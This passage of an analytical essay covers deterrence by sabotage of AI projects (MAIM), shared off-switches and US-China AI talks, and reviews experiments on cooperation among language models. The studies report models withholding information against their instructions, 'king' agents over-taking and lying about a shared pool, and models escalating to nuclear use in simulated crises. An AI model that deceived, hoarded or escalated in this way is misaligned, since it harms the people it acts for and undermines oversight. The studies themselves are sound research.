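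MIRI doubts that sabotage could be anywhere near reliable enough. Engineers who notice that someone has tampered with a model can go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games, the American and Chinese sides have often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. MIRI concludes that states would have to threaten wider punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war. It allows that a cautious government might give up a project that would probably fail, even if the gamble looked worthwhile on average.

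Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop anyone. It might push a rival towards less dangerous methods, or force it to divert money from research to protection. Delay also matters more if a state fears falling behind its rival. A year's delay would cancel a six-month lead, though it wouldn't stop either state from building superintelligence later.

A defender of MAIM, commenting below a critical essay, argues that stealing a rival's model is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. Theft would preserve the balance of power, but only by giving a second state the dangerous capability. If the main danger is that someone will lose control of superintelligence, theft makes that danger worse.

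### Avoiding a wider war

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, notes that the victim could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. In 2018 the American government said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would be taking a great risk if it attacked an American data centre. China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

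Fear of sabotage, which is meant to slow AI development, could also speed it up. A state that expects an attack may disperse its computers, move them underground or hurry to finish. Arnold adds that each side may want to strike first because it expects the other to, which is the problem the householder and the burglar faced. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to an early or mistaken attack, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

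*Superintelligence Strategy* is right that a race would be dangerous without MAIM, but its recommendations also carry risks. A state that leaves its data centres exposed makes sabotage easier for everyone, including a government that has misread the evidence.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely all this is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. Even if each step had an 80% chance, the result would be only 51%. Most of the 25% would also involve real attacks, so the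 figure doesn't measure the chance that fear alone keeps both sides from racing.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

Deterrence by sabotage resembles nuclear deterrence mainly in that both rely on each side leaving something undefended. An underground data centre would alarm a rival much as a missile shield would, because either would let its owner escape the rival's threats.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI |
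|---|---|---|
| What brings on an attack | The other side's nuclear strike | The other side's progress |
| Purpose of the attack | To punish | To stop a project |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres |
| What restraint consists of | Not using weapons that one has | Not building the weapon |

A threat to punish a nuclear strike can work for decades without being carried out. But a state that wants to stop a rival from gaining a capability has to keep deciding whether the rival has come too close, and attack before the rival has done any harm. Wildeford and Delaney add that a nuclear attack is usually easy to see coming and trace to its source, and that retaliation is very likely to succeed.

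Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM shouldn't be judged by this comparison. In their view, it doesn't rely on retaliation, so nobody needs to survive a first strike. They add that nobody needs to know who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing its project deters a state whoever is responsible. That is true of deterrence, but a victim that doesn't know who attacked may retaliate against the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja also claim less for MAIM than the comparison suggests, hoping only that it will hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

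The closest nuclear parallel is an attack on a country that is trying to get nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American efforts to stop Iran. By contrast, the superpowers considered attacking China's programme but never did. Two cases are little evidence, but it would not be surprising if states were more willing to attack a weak country than one that could do them great harm. China and the United States could both do an attacker great harm.

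Even if MAIM works, it only weakly supports the idea that greater power makes agents cooperate. It restrains states by keeping them from gaining a new power, and it relies on weapons they already have. Once one state had a superintelligence it could protect, the others could no longer restrain it.

### Sharing the off-switch, or needing it less

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM is meant to solve the detection problem. An international organisation would hold most of the world's advanced AI chips in a few secure sites and develop AI there. The organisation and every member state could monitor the work and halt it, starting with shared off-switches and using force only in extreme cases. Countries without leading AI projects, such as France and Britain, would also gain a say, which the original proposal leaves mainly to the great powers.

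This arrangement is somewhat like Genoa's, where the clans kept their weapons so that the podestà could not become a dictator. But the podestà was weak, whereas this organisation would control the most valuable machines in the world. Spreading the power to stop it also increases the risk of mistakes. If 20 members each independently had a 2% chance a year of halting the work by mistake, there would be a 33% chance of at least one mistaken halt in any given year. That would be tolerable if members used an off-switch, because the others could argue about it and turn the machines back on, but not if they used missiles. The beginning may be the hardest part, because the leading states would have to hand over their chips before they could be sure that others had done the same.

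Other writers would rather reduce the fear. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, rivals have reason to fight over it, and the winner may lose control of the technology. The paper concludes that states face a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, so they most need reliable information about each other.

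Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A state that can survive falling behind has less reason to attack whoever is ahead. But this resilience conflicts with MAIM, because an industry that can withstand attack is also harder to sabotage.

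### What governments did in 2026

Fear of AI got the United States and China talking. Until 2026, their only concrete understanding on AI was a 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An official dialogue began in Geneva in May 2024 but did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said that both governments considered reviving the talks because they were alarmed by Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic. Trump and Xi agreed to revive them in May 2026, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

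In September the US and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Such a channel could keep a government from mistaking a malfunction for an attack. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a November speech that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But it adds that Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

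After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced in an interview that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Bessent also said in the interview that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US government had issued its rule on rented chips that same week.

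These agreements cover accidents and the military use of AI. As the two governments have described them, none limits how capable a model either country may build, so they are evidence of some cooperation but not of the restraint that MAIM predicts. Bessent's remarks fit that prediction poorly, because a government that feared sabotage of the leading project would have less reason to insist on being ahead.

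### How to tell whether the threat is working

In April 2025 MIRI asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. This absence is hard to interpret. Perhaps threats had worked so well that nobody needed to attack, or no government believed that a rival was close. Successful covert sabotage might also look like an ordinary technical failure.

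Better evidence would be a state slowing a project after a rival warned it to, especially if records showed that the warning was the reason. Timing alone would not be enough because, as Delaney notes, a government that gave in might say it was worried about safety. The evidence for MAIM would also be stronger if states named the projects they would attack and then left their own data centres open to inspection, despite being able to hide them.

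The clearest evidence against the idea that threats of sabotage restrain states would be a state that let AI systems take over its AI research while a rival knew and did nothing. It would also count against the idea if a rival attacked and the victim rebuilt underground and carried on. Supporters of the idea could still explain away a rival's inaction by saying that the project had not been a real bid for dominance, unless they had said beforehand what would count as one.

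## Whether more capable AI models cooperate more

AI models may turn out to be agents themselves, as well as a technology that states fight over. Companies already use them to buy, negotiate and manage things on people's behalf, and researchers have tested them in many of the games that economists use to study people. Nearly all of these models are large language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions.

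A model's capability, meaning its skill at tasks, is different from its power to harm, which depends on what it controls. An experiment that compares a less capable model with a more capable one tests the effect of capability. To test the effect of power or danger, researchers have to keep the model the same and change how much it controls or how much it could lose.

### Giving the same whatever the danger

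Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games of the collective-risk dilemma, in which six players with 40 units each must give a total of 120 or risk losing whatever they have left. In the basic version, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%. As in Milinski's experiment, reaching the target is worthwhile only when the risk is above 50%.

Four of the five models gave about 20 units per player, an equal share of the target, at every risk level above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually gave far more than the target required. The last two columns of the table show averages over all risk levels. The best possible payoff was 25.5.

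| Model | Units given per player at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

A very cautious player might pay its share even at a risk of 10%, but four of the five models still paid at zero risk, when there was no disaster to prevent.

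In the game, the Claude, Gemini and GPT models gave almost as much at a low risk as at a high one, and misunderstanding the odds doesn't explain this. When Huynh and colleagues asked them outside the game whether giving an equal share or giving nothing would earn more on average, they usually answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed.

Telling the models that only their own cash mattered had more effect. At zero risk, Claude's gift fell from about 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 20 to 1.4, but both still gave about 20 at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna began to respond to the size of the risk, giving 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

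So most of this cooperation looks like a habit of contributing an equal share, and the risk of disaster had little effect on it. The habit is also fragile in mixed groups. Qwen3-235B typically gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

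Huynh and colleagues then calculated which models would spread if agents copied whoever earned more. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen, the model that gave least compared with its partners. At a risk of 90%, groups chosen this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. When there is only one group, a stingy player who makes it fail hurts everyone equally and still ends up ahead. In a larger population, other groups survive and their members earn more than the stingy player. Selection therefore favours cooperation only when there are several groups that can fail separately, a condition that a single civilisation does not meet.

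### Helping when it costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested cooperation without danger or conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information, and each needed four pieces, mostly from the others, to finish a task. Agents lost nothing by sharing information and kept their own copies. Every agent had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program that always asked for information, shared it and handed in its work finished about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

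Of the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 79% of what the simple program did and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 65%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% and its more capable relative o3 only 17%, but the eight models together don't suggest that capability makes models less cooperative. Across them, the correlation between performance and a popular rating of general ability was 0.16, though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

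Finishing tasks takes skill as well as willingness, so Yadav and colleagues tested the two separately by automating either the answers or the requests. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it knew how to ask for information and use it. When software made the requests and the model decided whether to answer, o3 reached only 15%, o3-mini 17% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. In the ordinary game, o3-mini had answered 95% of requests and o3 only 60%, but their similar scores here make that gap weaker evidence about the effect of capability than it first appears.

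In its private notes, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with. Its output almost tripled when it received a bonus, worth a tenth of a task, for each piece of information it shared. Some models withheld information even though all ten agents needed one another and had instructions to help, which counts against Cannon's hope that agents who need one another will cooperate.

### Developers matter more than size

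In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating and competing. But in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a prisoner's dilemma only once.

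A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). Between older and newer models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. If capability determined cooperation, we would expect both companies' models to have changed in the same direction.

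Within a company, larger models seemed more cooperative. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger ones about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. However, the larger models played only against programs with fixed strategies, and just once in each setting, while the smaller ones also played against other models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5% after its partner had defected, so its average depends heavily on how its partners behave. Size may therefore explain less of these gaps than it appears to. GPT-5 Nano's low score is more reliable, because it hardly ever cooperated with anyone.

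The models also differed in the last round, when their partners could no longer punish them. The prompt gave the number of rounds, usually ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a similar split, with Claude 4.6 cooperating with generous partners to the end and GPT-5.2 reliably defecting. Of these models, Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to fitting the argument from fear, because it stopped cooperating when its partner could no longer retaliate.

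### Contracts and mediators

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to contradict Affonso's. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. When the models played only once, the recent ones nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In Affonso's games, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70% of the time.

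Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Affonso's models usually played ten rounds and could respond to what their partners did, whereas Tewolde and colleagues' models played once and were told to maximise their own points. Both differences probably matter, since repeating the game restored much of the cooperation in *CoopEval*, and Huynh and colleagues found that a similar instruction sharply reduced giving at zero risk.

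Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation the better choice even for a selfish player. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the players sign a contract that makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

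Players can let a mediator decide for them. If both do, it cooperates on their behalf, and if only one does, it defects for that player. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates.

The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on them. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

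| Arrangement | Gain achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with a record of past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In a simulation where users gradually switched to whichever models earned most, the gain rose to 99% or more with repetition, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2% without any of them. Competition between selfish agents can therefore favour or destroy cooperation, depending on the rules.

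In the experiment, software collected every payment and carried out every promise for the models. Agents that nobody can overrule would have to enforce their own contracts, and the experiment doesn't show that they could. The Genoese had the same problem and needed a podestà, a governor hired from outside the city, who had his own soldiers.

### Longer memories

Repetition helps only if players remember earlier rounds, but remembering more of them doesn't always help. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models in four games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each one. The 
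models could see between none and 80 of the past rounds, depending on the test.

With no memory, the models often defected. A short memory usually made them cooperate more, but in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the memory grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with a memory of two rounds and 21% with a memory of 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more throughout.

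The content of the record mattered as well as its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long one in which everyone had cooperated, much of the cooperation returned. Seeing an old defection can apparently keep models retaliating against each other. Asking models to reason step by step often made the decline worse, but training one of them on examples of reasoning about the future raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points when it could see 80 rounds. Better memory and more reasoning can therefore each help or hinder cooperation, depending on what the model remembers and reasons about.

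### Kings and peasants

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) varied agents' power directly. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120, and in each of 12 rounds an ordinary agent could take up to $30. Whatever remained then doubled, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 remained, the pool was gone for good. In some versions, one agent moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. This agent was either a "boss", who could take no more than anyone else, or a "king", who could take everything that was left. In the harshest version, the king also told the others the size of the pool and could lie about it.

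Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. The second column shows the average drop in the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, compared with groups of equals. The other columns show that share for three of the models.

| Version | Average fall | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equals | – | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Boss | 34.5% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| King | 72.7% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
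| King who can lie | 87.3% | 60% | 0% | 20% |

Nobody could punish a king for taking more, but most of these kings took so much that they ruined themselves too. Each round, an agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left in the pool. Suppose the three peasants take $15 each from a full pool, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns $20, and the pool refills. A king who takes all $75 earns $25 once, and then nothing is left for anyone. Over 12 rounds, taking $15 each time would earn him about ten times as much.

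Many of the models could do this kind of sum. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions, but as king it took 96% of what the peasants had left and destroyed the pool in the first round. As in the collective-risk games, the model didn't act on its correct answer. Not all kings behaved badly. Groups under a GPT-4o or Gemini 3.1 Flash king always survived when the king couldn't lie. In the runs that Borah shows for GPT-4o and o3, the king took very little until the final round and then took a large share, which is the best plan for a selfish player.

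The experiment is good evidence that giving one agent more power often makes it less restrained. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone's power rises, because no version gave all four agents a king's powers, and the peasants could not retaliate.

### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

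Nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models, which learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. This resembles the last-round problem in repeated games, though Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, whose other details may have contributed.

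Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation replaced its chosen action with a more drastic one, as it occasionally did to represent an accident. The actions GPT-5.2 had chosen were already so extreme that an accident could easily lead to all-out war.

I wouldn't conclude from this that nuclear deterrence fails for machines. Every game had a winner, so a player could gain by launching an attack that in reality might destroy both countries. The prompts also described one leader as unpredictable, which may have encouraged the models to play that character. And Payne ran no matching crises without nuclear weapons, so we can't tell whether the weapons made the models more or less aggressive.

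### What such games can show

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that language models are not really parties to these games, because a model learns to predict text about people who have something to lose but has nothing to lose itself. They expect models that reason better to do more of whatever the stated payoffs reward, which would explain why reasoning models free-ride in some experiments and cooperate in others. The *CoopEval* results fit this well, since the same models defected when the payoffs rewarded defection and cooperated when a contract rewarded cooperation instead. The behaviour of o3 fits less well, because it withheld information even though sharing would not have lowered its payoff and its instructions favoured sharing.

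Downes and colleagues ran a pilot with 540 agents that shows how far a model's behaviour can depart from its interests. In one version, agents drew on a shared store and had to take an average of at least 13.75 units a period to survive. They could take more without hurting anyone, but between 22% and 32% of them, depending on the model, took too little and went bankrupt. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents were acting out a familiar story about sharing. They acknowledge that the pilot can't test cooperation, because one agent's choices never affected another's.

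Familiarity with a game may distort other results too. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is partly because the game appears so often in training data. A model trained on thousands of discussions of a game may repeat the standard answer without being able to work out a new case.

Small changes in wording or information can also affect how much models cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models how similar their partners were to them. In a public goods game, only Gemini cooperated at high rates once the stated similarity reached 60%. People respond to such information too, but a developer can change a model's response in the next version without anyone outside the company knowing.

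The games still have some use, because if a company lets a model trade or negotiate, the model's habits will have real effects whether or not it has anything to lose. But a habit of sharing in a game worth a few points is weak evidence of restraint in an agent that controls something dangerous and has strong goals of its own.

These results may also become outdated quickly. None of the experiments included the strongest models available in late 2026. The newest models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, are of the cheaper kind that companies run in large numbers. Cooperation in OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 1.5% within a few generations, so even a careful measurement of one model is a poor guide to how its successor will behave.
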